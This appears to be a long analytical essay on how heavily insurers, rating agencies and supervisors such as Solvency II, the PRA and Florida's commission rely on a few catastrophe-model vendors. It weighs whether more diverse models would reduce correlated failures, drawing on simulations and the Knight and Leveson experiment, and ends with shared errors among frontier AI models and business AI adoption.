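A.M. Best published a catastrophe stress test in November 2005 (Claims Journal, 2005) and modified it the next year. *Cat Risk and Data Quality in the Rating Process* (Mosher, 2009) describes the steps. The agency first subtracts the larger of the insurer's 1-in-100 wind loss and its 1-in-250 earthquake loss from the insurer's capital. It then raises the capital the insurer needs, because the insurer now owes claims and is waiting for reinsurers to pay. Finally, it subtracts a second loss, the larger of the 1-in-100 losses for wind and earthquake. Most companies could lose up to 15 points on A.M. Best's capital score without losing their rating. The limit was 30 points for those that managed catastrophe risk well and could raise money easily.

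The test uses the insurer's own loss estimates for both disasters. If an insurer's true 1-in-100 hurricane loss is $100 million but its vendor estimates $70 million, the test removes $140 million instead of $200 million. Adding a second disaster makes the test harder, but it also repeats the vendor's $30 million error.

A.M. Best therefore also uses checks that depend less on the vendor. *Catastrophe Analysis in A.M. Best Ratings* (Attanasio, 2012) lists specific disaster scenarios, the total value insured in each zone, and a comparison of the insurer's five worst past losses with the software's estimates for them. These checks can reveal a gross error, although five past losses provide little evidence about a 1-in-250 disaster.

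The current approach is similar. Burtone (2023), in *Incorporating Catastrophe Models into the Rating Analysis*, says that A.M. Best's analysts ask whether an insurer has changed vendors and why, although they are "not model auditors". This makes it harder for an insurer to switch quietly to whichever vendor gives the lowest figure. Burtone, McGuigan and Mount (2024), in *The Critical Function of Stress Testing*, describe a test that assumes one 1-in-100 loss has already happened, and they polled their audience on whether it should assume two.

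Their figures also show how much insurers rely on reinsurance. For the median US home and personal property insurer in 2022, a 1-in-500 loss would have equalled 93% of its capital before reinsurance and 37% after it. A rating based on the 37% figure assumes that the reinsurers can pay, and they may have used the same vendor's model to decide how much capital to hold.

S&P has made its test of insurers' capital more demanding for the rarest catastrophes, where vendors' estimates are least reliable. It used to apply a 1-in-250-year loss to every insurer, but since November 2023 it has used losses from 1-in-200 to 1-in-500 years, depending on the level of stress, according to S&P Global Ratings' *Insurer Risk-Based Capital Adequacy* (2023).

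For bonds, S&P now says it will depart from the modelled result if the industry's view of a risk changes or the escrowed version of the model no longer captures it. S&P Global Ratings' *How We Analyze Insurance-Linked Securities* (2023) says these adjustments generally move its assessment of the insured risk by no more than two notches. This limit lets analysts correct a moderate error but keeps the rating fairly close to the vendor's estimate.

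Both agencies say they don't favour any vendor, but S&P's rules for bonds still help the established ones. S&P is unlikely to rate a bond that an insurer has modelled with its own software. Artemis' *Standard & Poor’s on the catastrophe bond rating process* reported that in 2014 S&P named only RMS, AIR and EQECAT as vendors whose models an insurer could run itself. By then S&P had rated 89% by value of all catastrophe bonds issued since 1999, so an insurer that wanted to sell a rated bond had a strong reason to keep a relationship with one of the three. S&P's caution is understandable, since an insurer that modelled its own bond would gain from a low estimate of the risk.

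### Moody's and RMS

Moody's became the first rating agency to move into catastrophe modelling when it bought RMS in 2021, according to Intelligent Insurer's *Leading cat risk modelling firm acquired for $2bn by Moody's* (2021). Artemis' *RMS being sold to Moody’s for US $2 billion* said the industry might have questions about a rating agency owning a leading vendor.

Moody's owns RMS and also rates some of the insurers that buy RMS's software. Its rating analysts might favor insurers that use RMS. Even if they don't, insurers might believe they do and choose RMS to be safe, which could increase RMS's market share. Analysts might also hesitate to say publicly that a new version of the software was wrong. RMS answers that it belongs to Moody's Analytics, which is "operationally and legally separate" from the rating agency.

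Separating Moody's rating business from RMS can keep salespeople out of rating decisions and confidential data away from RMS, but both businesses still earn money for the same shareholders. Artemis put RMS's expected 2021 revenue at about $320 million. The press reports of the sale did not point to any biased rating, and A.M. Best and S&P, which also assess insurers, do not own RMS. The conflict of interest would matter most after another update like version 11, when Moody's analysts would have to decide how far to trust RMS's new figures over AIR's.

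## What Solvency II and other supervisors required

A rating agency can downgrade an insurer, but a public supervisor can make it raise capital or stop selling policies. Supervisors in the European Union work under Solvency II, adopted in 2009 and in force since 2016. The law makes each insurer responsible for any catastrophe model it buys. Heinrich and colleagues blame Solvency II for the small number of vendors. They misdescribe the law but may still be partly right.

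### Two ways to calculate capital

Under Solvency II, an insurer needs enough capital to cover its 1-in-200 loss. It can calculate the amount with a standard formula, which is the same for everyone, or with an internal model that its national supervisor has approved.

For windstorms and similar perils, the standard formula mostly multiplies the value of the insured property by a factor that the law sets for each country. Suppose the windstorm factor is 0.1% and an insurer covers property worth €50 billion. Its windstorm charge is then €50 million, before adjustments for location and reinsurance, and the insurer can calculate this without a vendor's software. But the formula doesn't account for how well the buildings withstand wind. If the insurer mostly covers concrete offices, its true 1-in-200 windstorm loss may be only €35 million, and an internal model would let it hold less capital.

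An internal model can replace the whole standard formula or just one part, such as the catastrophe charge. Article 112 of Solvency II, which the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) publishes as *General provisions for the approval of full and partial internal models*, gives a supervisor six months to decide on a complete application. The supervisor can later ask the insurer for the standard formula's result, a second estimate from a different source.

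Few insurers use internal models, but those that do tend to be large. Grochola and Schluetter (2023) report that 91 of 2,458 European insurers used a partial internal model in 2020 and 56 used a full one, or 6% in total. *EU Risk-Focused Framework of Insurance Supervision Around Data and Models* (Hamer, 2024), a set of EIOPA slides for US regulators, also counts 147 individual insurers with internal models, along with 33 groups, and puts the market share of internal models at 53%. These figures don't show how many of the internal models include a catastrophe model. Hamer says that those covering catastrophes often use a vendor's intellectual property.

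The standard formula can also produce correlated errors. If it sets a country's windstorm factor at 0.1% when the right figure is 0.13%, every insurer that uses the formula holds 23% too little capital for windstorms there. Lawmakers and their advisers would have made the mistake, and it could affect more companies than a vendor's mistake would. Cundy reports that EIOPA has considered calibrating the formula with open-source catastrophe models such as Climada, which would at least let outsiders look for errors.

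### The tests for an internal model

An insurer that wants to build a vendor's windstorm model into its internal model has to show that it relies on the result. According to EIOPA's *Use test*, the text of Article 120, the internal model must play an important role in the insurer's decisions about risk and capital, so the insurer can't keep one set of figures for its supervisor and another for running the business. More detailed rules from EIOPA also require the results to trigger action where relevant. If windstorms become the insurer's largest risk, for example, its managers might buy more reinsurance. EIOPA's *Guidelines on the use of internal models*, which took effect in April 2015, suggest that supervisors interview directors and read board minutes to check how well the directors understand the internal model.

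The use test gives managers a reason to care whether the figures are right. It also helps a vendor's error spread within the company, because the estimate behind the capital requirement has to guide other decisions too.

The insurer must then show that its statistics meet EIOPA's *Statistical quality standards*, which require sound methods, realistic assumptions and accurate, complete data sets that the insurer updates at least once a year. The standards prescribe no particular method, but the implementing rules, as reproduced by the legal database Better Regulation, require insurers to take "generally accepted market practice" into account when choosing techniques.

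Market practice also plays a part in the calibration test, which checks that the capital figure protects customers as well as the 1-in-200 standard would. EIOPA's *Calibration standards* let a supervisor ask insurers to run their internal models on benchmark portfolios. Suppose ten insurers run the same portfolio, whose true 1-in-200 loss is €100 million. Nine use the same vendor's catastrophe model and get €70 million, while the tenth uses a different model and gets €100 million. The tenth insurer's figure is correct, but it looks 43% too high beside the others. Its supervisor would be very unlikely to penalise it for caution, but its shareholders may ask why it needs so much more capital than its competitors.

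Validation means testing the internal model regularly against experience and new information. Experience is a weak test for rare disasters. If large losses follow the power law used earlier, with an exponent of 2, an insurer that underestimates its 1-in-200 loss by 30% still has about a 90% chance of going ten years without a loss above its estimate. EIOPA's *Validation standards* also require the insurer to vary its key assumptions. For example, it could raise the vendor's rate of severe storms by a fifth to show its board how much more capital it would need, although this wouldn't show which rate is right.

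Each year the insurer must also trace its profits and losses to the risks that caused them. It must document its internal model in enough detail for an independent expert to run it, and list the model's material weaknesses in a single document. EIOPA's rules require the documentation to cover the risks that arise from using external models.

### What the vendor keeps secret

Under Article 126, in EIOPA's *External models and data*, an insurer must meet these tests even if its model or data came from a third party. EIOPA's *Understanding of external models and data* also requires the insurer to demonstrate a detailed understanding of the parts it bought, including their limitations.

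These requirements are hard to meet when the vendor treats its methods as trade secrets, and some insurers had signed contracts that barred them from sharing what they knew. EIOPA issued an opinion on the problem in 2012. The press report *Eiopa warns on use of external data in internal capital models* says that EIOPA would not accept confidentiality clauses as a reason for withholding information from supervisors. According to a legal summary in Mondaq's *EIOPA report on good practices for disclosure and selling of variable annuities*, supervisors could request any other information they needed and had to reject applications they could not assess.

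The opinion put the penalty on the insurer, although the vendor held the information. A single insurer has little leverage over a vendor with only one large rival. But the vendor's customers with internal models all need much the same documents, so a vendor that refused to supply them would risk losing all of those customers. Smaller insurers often have a broker run the software for them. *Catastrophe models and solvency II*, by the Spanish insurance group MAPFRE, notes that companies without a licence of their own usually have to sign a non-disclosure agreement before they can see the documentation.

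Under the 2015 guidelines, insurers should also validate the relevant parts of a vendor's model themselves, justify their choice of optional settings, and allow for bias in the vendor's analysis. Under one guideline, an insurer should be satisfied it is "not overly reliant on one provider" and should plan for that provider's failure. This comes close to a rule about vendor concentration, but it sets no limit and applies to each insurer separately. Twenty insurers could each have a sensible plan to switch from RMS to AIR, but they would all depend on AIR if they all switched.

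EIOPA now treats vendors and brokers as part of an insurer's outsourcing chain. Hamer classes their work as critical outsourcing, which gives supervisors the right to inspect premises anywhere along the chain and requires the insurer to have an exit plan. This seems broader than the guidelines, which had called for an outsourcing agreement over an external model only where the insurer didn't operate it directly. Inspecting a vendor could in principle reveal a mistake that affects all its customers, which reviews of single insurers aren't designed to do, but Hamer gives no example of such an inspection.

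The rules on model changes matter most when a vendor releases a new version. EIOPA's *Policy for changing the full and partial internal models* requires an insurer to get approval before it makes a major change, and gives the supervisor up to six months to decide. After an update like RMS's in 2011, an insurer could therefore spend months calculating its capital from figures the vendor had already replaced. The delay is useful when the new figures are lower, because it stops the insurer from cutting its capital before the supervisor has checked them.

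### Did Solvency II narrow the market?

Under Solvency II, supervisors approve an individual insurer's internal model. They don't certify a vendor's catastrophe model for general use, so a second insurer using the same software has to make its own case. The law also leaves the choice of method open, so a new vendor needs no licence from EIOPA before it can sell. Heinrich and colleagues are right that supervisory approval is required, but they misdescribe it when they write that insurers have "to use only certified risk models" and that this has left only a few firms supplying them.

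The dates don't fit the charge well either, because the vendors dominated the market long before Solvency II took effect in 2016. In Heinrich and colleagues' data from Bermuda, the share of insurers using a single vendor rose from 35% in 2012 to 49% in 2015, though some of that rise could reflect companies preparing early. Bermuda is outside the EU and has its own capital rules, which the EU recognises as equivalent to Solvency II. Also, since 94% of European insurers use the standard formula, most never need a supervisor to approve a catastrophe model as part of an internal model.

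Solvency II may well discourage large insurers that use internal models from adding a second catastrophe model vendor. An insurer with two catastrophe models in its internal model has to understand, validate and document both, and defend the way it combines them. If each vendor releases a significant update every two years, the insurer faces an average of one a year, and any of them may need approval. The use test is also harder to meet, because a catastrophe model that staff consult only occasionally is hard to present as central to the business. The insurer could avoid some of the paperwork by keeping the second product outside its internal model and using it only as a check, but the second vendor's estimate would then affect its capital only if the check led it to change something.

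Dickie Whitaker of Oasis, who complained about approval costs, runs a platform that would gain if insurers used more catastrophe models. EIOPA, which rejected his complaint, was defending its own rules. It told Cundy that its conditions protect policyholders and that the number of models can't be the only measure of quality. That is reasonable, but it doesn't address the cost, and neither side offered figures.

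Insurers may also be drawn towards whatever other insurers use. Amlin and the Oxford Martin School warn that rules meant to reduce systemic risk can inadvertently make companies behave alike, and that an insurer seeking approval gains little from an approach it knows differs from its peers'. The statistical and calibration rules refer to market practice, which gives this worry some basis in law. A supervisor could read those references as requiring competent work or as favouring familiar methods.

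Approval of internal models may soon become more burdensome. Insurance Europe, the industry's trade body, complains in its *Response to EC Solvency II better regulation consultation* of "new frictional and uneconomic requirements for internal models" in a revision due in early 2027, though it has an interest in opposing extra work. It also says that the revision strengthens supervisors' powers over risks to the whole financial system, which would include a shared vendor error.

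Researchers could test whether Solvency II's approval costs discouraged the use of a second vendor by comparing how many vendors European insurers used before and after the rules took effect in 2016. If the costs had this effect, use of second vendors should have fallen more among insurers with internal models than among similar insurers on the standard formula. Without such a comparison, Solvency II most likely made existing concentration somewhat harder for the largest insurers to reduce, rather than creating it.

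### Tests set in London

In its reviews, EIOPA mostly checks whether an individual insurer's calculation is sound. It also compares internal models across countries, and Hamer says this work has led to changes in the models. Such comparisons are good at finding an insurer that differs from the rest, but they cannot reveal a mistake that all the insurers have made.

Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) told Cundy that it uses stress and scenario tests to see whether insurers rely too heavily on one vendor, and that these tests include catastrophe models besides those of the dominant vendors. If most insurers report a loss of £70 million from a storm and several other models give about £100 million, the PRA has a reason to question estimates across the market. The comparison can therefore reveal a shared error, as long as the additional models don't share it too.

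The PRA also does its own research on assumptions that vendors may have in common. In 2018 it published work on whether US hurricanes come in clusters, which affects how bad the worst years can be. Suppose an average of 1.7 hurricanes strike the United States each year. If the storms are independent, four or more strike in about 9% of years. If instead half of all years are quiet, with an average of 0.7, and half are active, with an average of 2.7, the overall average is still 1.7, but four or more strike in about 15% of years. A vendor that ignored clustering could therefore get the average right and still underestimate the worst years, and an insurer would not find the error by comparing that vendor with another that also ignored clustering.

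Lloyd's of London is a market in which separate syndicates sell insurance. It gives them all the same set of disasters, such as a major hurricane striking Miami, and asks each one how much it would lose. Because Lloyd's chooses the events, a vendor's estimate of how often they occur does not affect the answer, but the estimated size of the loss can matter a great deal. For the Houston hurricane described earlier, Lloyd's scenario put the total loss at $96 billion, while a large vendor put it at $42 billion. A syndicate that bears 0.5% of the total would lose $480 million under Lloyd's estimate and $210 million under the vendor's.

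Lloyd's can add up the syndicates' answers to each scenario to see how much the whole market would lose from one event. But syndicates may still use a vendor's damage curves to work out their answers, and those that do will share any error in the curves. Syndicates also know the scenarios in advance and can arrange their reinsurance to suit. And a fixed list doesn't test for disasters that nobody thought to include. The Thai floods of 2011, which the vendors had largely left out of their models, cost Lloyd's an estimated £1.4 billion, according to Amlin and the Oxford Martin School.

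### Bermuda's survey

The Bermuda Monetary Authority collects yearly figures on vendor use from insurers' statutory filings. It reviews each filing and publishes the combined results, so outsiders can track how much the market depends on particular vendors.

The survey provides information about the whole market, but it can't reveal an error in a model. If every respondent used AIR's model and it was wrong, the survey would show only that they all relied on it. The survey also leaves out the special purpose insurers through which investors take on catastrophe risk, although the authority calls their contribution significant.

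Amlin and the Oxford Martin School suggested a further step, an industry-wide stress test that assumes a major flaw in a major model. Bermuda's figures are good enough for a rough version. In 2024 the average loss over the worst 1% of years would have consumed 43.4% of an insurer's capital before reinsurance and 29.5% after it, so reinsurers would have paid the equivalent of 13.9%. Suppose the estimates behind those figures are 30% too low. The loss before reinsurance is then

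43.4% / 0.7 = 62.0% of capital.

If the reinsurers have already paid all they agreed to, the insurer bears the whole increase:

62.0% − 13.9% = 48.1% of capital.

An average insurer in Bermuda would therefore lose nearly half its capital and survive. That is fairly reassuring about a 30% error, but less so for insurers with thinner capital than average. The authority also removed some outliers before calculating the ratios, and the reinsurers that owe the 13.9% may have relied on the same vendor.

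### Florida's hurricane commission

Florida reviews the catastrophe models themselves. In 1995 the state legislature created the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology, which sets standards for hurricane models. Its team, which includes a meteorologist, an engineer and a statistician, visits each vendor and can examine material that the vendor keeps from its customers. The commission then votes on whether the model meets the standards. Home insurers can use modelled losses to justify their prices only if the commission has accepted the model.

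A single review by Florida's commission can protect every insurer that uses a model, whereas Solvency II requires each insurer to investigate the same software for itself. RMS withdrew its five-year forecast from Florida after the commission's reviewers drafted their objections. But the commission's authority extends only to home insurance prices, so reinsurers could go on using the forecast to set their own prices.

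Common standards can also make the accepted models more alike. The commission expects vendors to base their hurricane frequencies on the National Hurricane Center's record of past storms. This makes it harder for a vendor to choose a storm history that suits it, but any gap in the record can then affect every accepted hurricane model.

The phrase "certified risk models" describes Florida better than the EU. Certification in Florida has not left insurers with only two products, since regulators had approved all seven of the hurricane models in Heitfield's study. But insurers did not spread evenly among the approved models. According to AIR, most of the state's largest home insurers were using AIR's software in 2011.

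## Whether more diverse models would make insurers safer

Supervisors could encourage insurers to use different catastrophe models so that fewer of them share the same errors. In a simulated insurance market, Heinrich and colleagues found that events in which more than 10% of companies failed were 63% less common with four catastrophe models than with one. But no two of the simulated models underestimated the same risk. Models from real vendors sometimes do, so the real benefit is probably smaller.

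### A simulated insurance market

The simulation contains 20,000 properties of equal value in four regions. The market starts with 20 insurers and four reinsurers. New companies enter at random, and a company leaves if it goes bankrupt or can't find enough business for its capital. Insurers can buy reinsurance or issue catastrophe bonds. Companies pay 40% of their profits to shareholders.

Each region has a catastrophe about once every 33 years. It damages every property there to some degree and destroys between 25% and 100% of the region's insured value. The damage follows a power law with an exponent of 2, so the chance that a catastrophe destroys more than a fraction x of that value is

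(1/x² − 1) / 15.

The average catastrophe therefore destroys 40% of the value, and one in five destroys more than half. By comparison, no hurricane in recent decades has come close to destroying a quarter of the insured property in Florida.

Each insurer uses a single catastrophe model to decide how much business it can accept. Every model estimates the risk at half its true level in one of the four regions and at twice its true level in the other three. An insurer needs capital of at least twice its estimated 1-in-200 loss in its worst region, and it tries to keep its estimated risk about equal across regions.

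Suppose an insurer has capital of 200 and its catastrophe model estimates the 1-in-200 loss at 100 in every region, but the true loss is 200 in region A and 50 in each of the others. Ignoring reinsurance, the insurer has just enough capital for region A and four times what it needs for any other region. It also has 57% of its true risk in the one region the model underestimates.

Heinrich and colleagues compared four versions of this market. In the first, every company uses a catastrophe model that underestimates risk in region A. In the second, half of them use a model that underestimates risk in region B instead. In the last, there are four models, each used by a quarter of the companies and each underestimating risk in a different region. They ran each version 400 times for 4,000 months. The same disasters happened at the same times in every version, so luck with the disasters can't explain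 the differences.

### Fewer large waves of failure

The table counts the events in which more than 10% of insurers and reinsurers failed. In the last two columns, companies hold capital equal to their estimated 1-in-200 loss instead of twice that amount.

| Catastrophe models in use | Double capital, with reinsurance | Double capital, no reinsurance | Single capital, with reinsurance | Single capital, no reinsurance |
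|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 4,212 | 4,385 | 22,486 | 21,928 |
| Two | 3,013 | 2,453 | 16,137 | 12,699 |
| Three | 1,981 | 1,686 | 12,419 | 7,952 |
| Four | 1,561 | 1,229 | 10,323 | 5,441 |

With double capital and reinsurance, a simulated market with one catastrophe model had a large wave of failures about every 32 years, and a market with four models had one about every 85 years. Both rates are too high for real insurers, partly because the simulated insurers prepare for a single catastrophe rather than a whole year's losses, so only the comparison between markets is informative.

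Using four catastrophe models instead of one hardly changed the total number of events in which any company failed. With one model, the worst events regularly ruined up to a third of the companies, but with four, very few ruined more than 27%. As in the earlier example of 20 insurers on one coast, using different vendors mainly stops failures from happening together.

With double capital, reinsurance made large events slightly rarer when everyone used the same catastrophe model, but 17% to 27% more common when the market used two or more. With single capital, reinsurance made large events more common in every case, by 3% with one catastrophe model and by 90% with four. When a reinsurer fails, it leaves its customers with unpaid claims, and model diversity doesn't prevent this contagion. Reinsurance was still useful, because more properties generally went uninsured without it.

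Extra capital reduced large events more than extra model diversity did. In a market with reinsurance and one catastrophe model, doubling the required capital cut large events by 81%, from 22,486 to 4,212. Keeping the lower requirement and adding three more catastrophe models cut them by 54%. However, capital is expensive, and Heinrich and colleagues did not compare the costs of the two approaches.

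Diversity also increased the supply of insurance. With double capital and reinsurance, the number of uninsured properties fell from about 6,000 to about 3,000, and the average number of insurers rose from 54 to around 66. Insurers' spare capital rose by 55%. Prices hardly moved, with premiums rising by 0.9% and reinsurance prices falling by 1.6%.

Heinrich and colleagues explain that insurers sharing one catastrophe model find it harder to spread their risks. They all consider the same region safe and demand too much capital for business anywhere else. With four catastrophe models, every region has some insurers that consider it the safest, so some of the extra cover probably comes from companies that underestimate the risk.

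### What the simulation assumes

The four catastrophe models have four different weak regions because Heinrich and colleagues designed them that way. If each vendor's weak region were random, the chance that all four would differ is

(4 × 3 × 2 × 1) / 4⁴ = 24/256 = 9.4%.

The simulated vendors are therefore more diverse than vendors with unrelated errors would usually be. At the other extreme, if all four underestimated region A, the market would behave as if it had only one catastrophe model. Amlin and the Oxford Martin School warn that catastrophe models fitted to the same historical data will have correlated errors, and that even very different models may make the same wrong prediction about an extreme event.

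Heinrich told Cundy that limited computing time had kept the team from testing more than four catastrophe models. Letting the models' weak regions overlap would be a more useful extension than adding a fifth model. The simulation's code is public, so other researchers could try this.

The simulation also leaves out a drawback of diversity. Its insurers all charge the same market price, and their catastrophe models affect only how much business they accept. In a real market, an insurer that underestimates a risk can also undercut its rivals. The British actuarial study of the winner's curse found that this undercutting lowers prices most when insurers' errors are unrelated.

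*Preventing insurance industry bankruptcy cascade requires more diverse risk models*, INET Oxford's announcement of the study, calls the simulation "a good match" for real catastrophe insurance, but the evidence for this is limited. Simulated prices rise and fall in cycles of eight or 11 years, compared with eight in the real market. Their average and spread match the real ones only because the researchers rescaled them. The simulation also produces a realistic mix of large and small companies. None of these checks tests how often a vendor's error bankrupts insurers, and Heinrich and colleagues describe the results as coming from "an entirely hypothetical world".

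The simulation isn't independent of the white paper either. According to INET Oxford's *Systemic risk of modelling in the insurance sector*, the researchers developed it with MS Amlin, the insurer behind the white paper.

### Separate programmers, the same mistakes

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) gives some idea of how independent errors are when people work separately. In the experiment, 27 students at two American universities each wrote their own version of the same program without discussing it with each other. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile.

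Each program had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more. Six programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the tests. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 tests. This happened on 1,255 tests, and on two of those, eight programs failed.

Some parts of the problem seem to have been hard for everyone. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not after rounding. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different orders. The shared failures involved programs from both universities, and the programmer with the most experience in this kind of software made several of the common mistakes.

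Knight and Leveson suggest another possible reason, that testing removes unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones. The same could happen with catastrophe models. A vendor that checks its results against Hurricane Andrew will probably notice an error that affects similar storms, but an error about a kind of storm missing from everyone's records could go unnoticed at every vendor.

Insurers have also made the same mistakes as one another without a vendor's software. In 1693 a French fleet attacked about 400 merchant ships sailing together, and 33 underwriters went bankrupt, according to Heinrich and colleagues. Many of the underwriters had accepted the same risk and badly underestimated it.

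Diversity still helped in the software experiment. The average program failed 702 times in a million tests. A majority vote among three of the 27 programs, picked at random, would fail about 37 times in a million, based on how many programs failed on each test. That is about 95% fewer failures than the average program had, but if the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed only about once in a million.

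These figures come from one small problem, and Knight and Leveson caution that other programs may behave differently. Some supporters of the voting method criticised the experiment, but Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had described it inaccurately.

Insurers could not run a similar experiment on catastrophe models, because they would need to see many extreme disasters. Engineers have the same difficulty with software that almost never fails. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that separately written versions of such software fail independently.

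Cost was long a major obstacle to the voting method, because three versions of a program cost about three times as much as one. AI has made programs much cheaper to write, and The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with many versions again. But if one foundation model writes all the versions, they may share its mistakes.

### Should everyone use the best catastrophe model?

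Heinrich and colleagues suggest that diversity may be worth having even if one vendor is better than the rest. Their simulation can't test this, because they made all four catastrophe models equally accurate to isolate the effect of diversity.

Suppose the best vendor has a 10% chance of badly underestimating a risk, its only rival has a 40% chance, and their errors are independent. If all 20 insurers on a coast use the best vendor, there is a 10% chance that all 20 will be short of capital, so the expected number short is two. If ten switch to the rival, the chance that all 20 are short falls to 4%, but the expected number rises to five, and the chance that at least ten are short rises from 10% to 46%.

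The better choice depends on how much worse it is for insurers to get into trouble together. If the harm is proportional to the number short of capital, they should all use the best vendor. Suppose instead that it grows with the square of that number, so 20 insurers in trouble are four times as bad as ten. If everyone uses the best vendor, the expected harm is

0.10 × 20² = 40.

If ten insurers use a rival that is wrong with probability q, it is

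10² × [0.1 × (1 − q) + 0.9 × q] + 20² × 0.1 × q = 10 + 120q.

The two are equal when q is 25%. Under this assumption, splitting the market is worthwhile if the rival is less than two and a half times as likely as the best vendor to be wrong.

Pooling claims data would also improve vendors' damage estimates, though it would make their errors more alike. If four vendors each have a quarter of the industry's data, the random error in each one's estimates is about twice what it would be with all the data. The European insurance supervisor is right to insist on quality as well as variety, because adding a poor catastrophe model could leave more insurers short of capital.

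But insurers may not be able to tell which vendor is best. An Oxford Martin School article points out that people often compare models with other models rather than with reality, and that someone with a good record of predicting risk may just have been lucky. Suppose one vendor gives a large loss a 1% yearly chance and another gives it 0.5%, and the first is right. On a logarithmic scale, each year adds an average of

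0.01 × ln(0.01 / 0.005) + 0.99 × ln(0.99 / 0.995) = 0.0019

to the evidence for the first vendor. Odds of 20 to 1 in its favour require a total of ln 20, or about 3.0, which would take around 1,500 years.

Combining results from 50 unrelated regions would reduce this to about 30 years, if the same vendor were right in all of them. Insurers can also test some parts of a catastrophe model, such as its damage curves, after each storm. But for the rarest losses, a rule that everyone should use the best vendor would in practice mean using the one with the best reputation.

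### Blending estimates or using different vendors

Each company in the simulation uses a single catastrophe model, so the simulation tests diversity across a market, but not whether an insurer should combine several vendors' estimates. Combining estimates can have quite different effects.

The 20 insurers in the earlier example each have a true 1-in-200 loss of $100 million. Suppose two equally good vendors make unrelated errors, and each has a one-in-four chance of estimating that loss at $70 million. Ten insurers could use each vendor, or all 20 could hold capital equal to the average of the two estimates.

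If one vendor is wrong, the average is $85 million. A hurricane that costs each insurer $80 million then ruins ten insurers in the split market and none in the market that blends. At $90 million each, the hurricane still ruins ten in the split market but all 20 in the market that blends.

The table gives the yearly chances if large losses follow the power law used earlier, with an exponent of 2.

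| Arrangement | Average failures a year | Chance that at least ten fail | Chance that all 20 fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| All use one vendor | 0.126 | 0.63% | 0.63% |
| Ten use each vendor | 0.126 | 0.73% | 0.53% |
| All use the average | 0.121 | 0.60% | 0.60% |

Under all three arrangements, hurricanes that cost more than $100 million ruin every insurer, which accounts for 0.50 percentage points of the chance that all 20 fail. Splitting the market removes three-quarters of the remaining chance, while blending removes only a fifth. But splitting makes it more likely that at least ten insurers fail, because a mistake by either vendor is enough to cause that.

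A supervisor should therefore prefer a split market if ten surviving insurers could take over the others' policies, and blending if ten failures would already require a government bailout.

Insurers have an incentive to blend models, because blending lowers each insurer's yearly chance of failure from 0.63% to 0.60% in this example, before counting the cost of a second licence. Choosing an equally accurate but less popular vendor doesn't lower that chance, although an insurer that survives its competitors may be able to charge higher prices afterwards.

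Blending models would work unusually well in Heinrich and colleagues' simulated market. An insurer that averaged two of the catastrophe models would estimate (0.5 + 2) / 2 = 1.25 times the true risk in each region that one of them underestimates, and twice the true risk in the other two. It would never underestimate a region's risk, but only because no two models underestimate the same region.

Amlin and the Oxford Martin School note that combining predictions also works well in machine learning, where most of the gain usually comes from the first few predictions combined. But machine learning programmers can check predictions against many known answers. An insurer that blends two catastrophe models has far less evidence for deciding how much weight to give each.

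An insurer can also use a second vendor's catastrophe model to check the first, investigating whenever their estimates are far apart. Knight and Leveson describe a similar check in a flap control system on the Airbus A310, which ran two separately written programs. If their results differed by too much, the system disconnected and the crew used backup procedures. On some Swedish railways, signals turned red when two programs disagreed. Averaging estimates of $70 million and $100 million to get $85 million would hide the disagreement. Comparing the estimates won't reveal an error, however, if both vendors make the same mistake.

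### A score for diversity

Amlin and the Oxford Martin School tried to measure model diversity as part of their scorecard for insurers. An insurer rates itself from 0 to 5 on ten factors, multiplies each rating by a weight, adds up the results and divides by five. The total runs from 0 to 100 (worst). Model diversity has a weight of 14, the joint highest.

The scorecard measures it by entropy, which is higher when a company relies more evenly on its catastrophe models. If x₁ to xₙ are the shares of influence of n catastrophe models, the normalised entropy is

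−(x₁ ln x₁ + … + xₙ ln xₙ) / ln n.

It is 1 when all have equal influence and close to 0 when one has nearly all of it. In the white paper's example, a company uses three catastrophe models, and one has five times as much influence as each of the others. The shares are 1/7, 1/7 and 5/7, so the entropy is

[2 × (1/7) × ln 7 + (5/7) × ln(7/5)] / ln 3 = 0.796 / 1.099 = 0.72.

The company therefore rates itself 3 out of 5 for diversity, which adds 14 × 3 / 5 = 8.4 points to its total. If the company relied on all three equally, it would add no points.

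Dividing by ln n can worsen a company's score when it adds a model. A company that relies equally on two catastrophe models has an entropy of 1. If it starts using a third for 1% of its decisions, its entropy falls to 0.68 and its score gets worse by at least 8.4 points. Without the division, its entropy would rise slightly.

The measure can also make a concentrated market look diverse. In Bermuda's 2024 survey, half the large insurers used only AIR, 37% used only RMS and 13% used both. If the insurers using both relied on each equally, the market as a whole would have a normalised entropy of 0.99.

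Entropy also doesn't measure whether the catastrophe models make different mistakes. An insurer that relies equally on two vendors gets a perfect score even if the vendors' models make identical errors. The effective-number formula given earlier accounts for correlation, but insurers rarely have enough data to estimate it. And because each insurer scores only itself, 20 insurers that all average the same two vendors' models would each get a perfect score, although they could all fail together.

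Amlin and the Oxford Martin School advise against using the scorecard for regulation, because companies would find ways to improve their scores without reducing the risk. A supervisor would learn more from stress tests that include several catastrophe models, as Britain's do.

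## How often frontier AI models make the same mistakes

Insurers can't measure how similar AIR's and RMS's errors are, because too few extreme disasters have been recorded. AI models are much easier to compare, since researchers can give two of them 10,000 questions and count how often both choose the same wrong answer. Researchers have found many shared errors among models from different companies, but disagree about how much of this overlap is surprising.

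### Who supplies the AI that businesses use

More than half of businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026, according to *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (FRED Blog, 2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. The Ramp AI Index, from the corporate card company Ramp, measures such payments. Benaich (2026) reports in *AI adoption in 2026* that the index covers more than 85,000 US businesses and stood at 55.9% in September. Ramp's customers may not be typical, and the index doesn't count free use.

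In April, 34.4% of the businesses in the index paid Anthropic and 32.3% paid OpenAI, the two leading suppliers, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic finally beat OpenAI in business AI adoption* (2026). Those shares add up to 66.7%, but only 50.6% of businesses paid for any AI product, so at least 16% must have paid both. Ramp's economist also reports a 16% overlap, up from 8% a year earlier (Kharazian, in *Anthropic's breakout month*).

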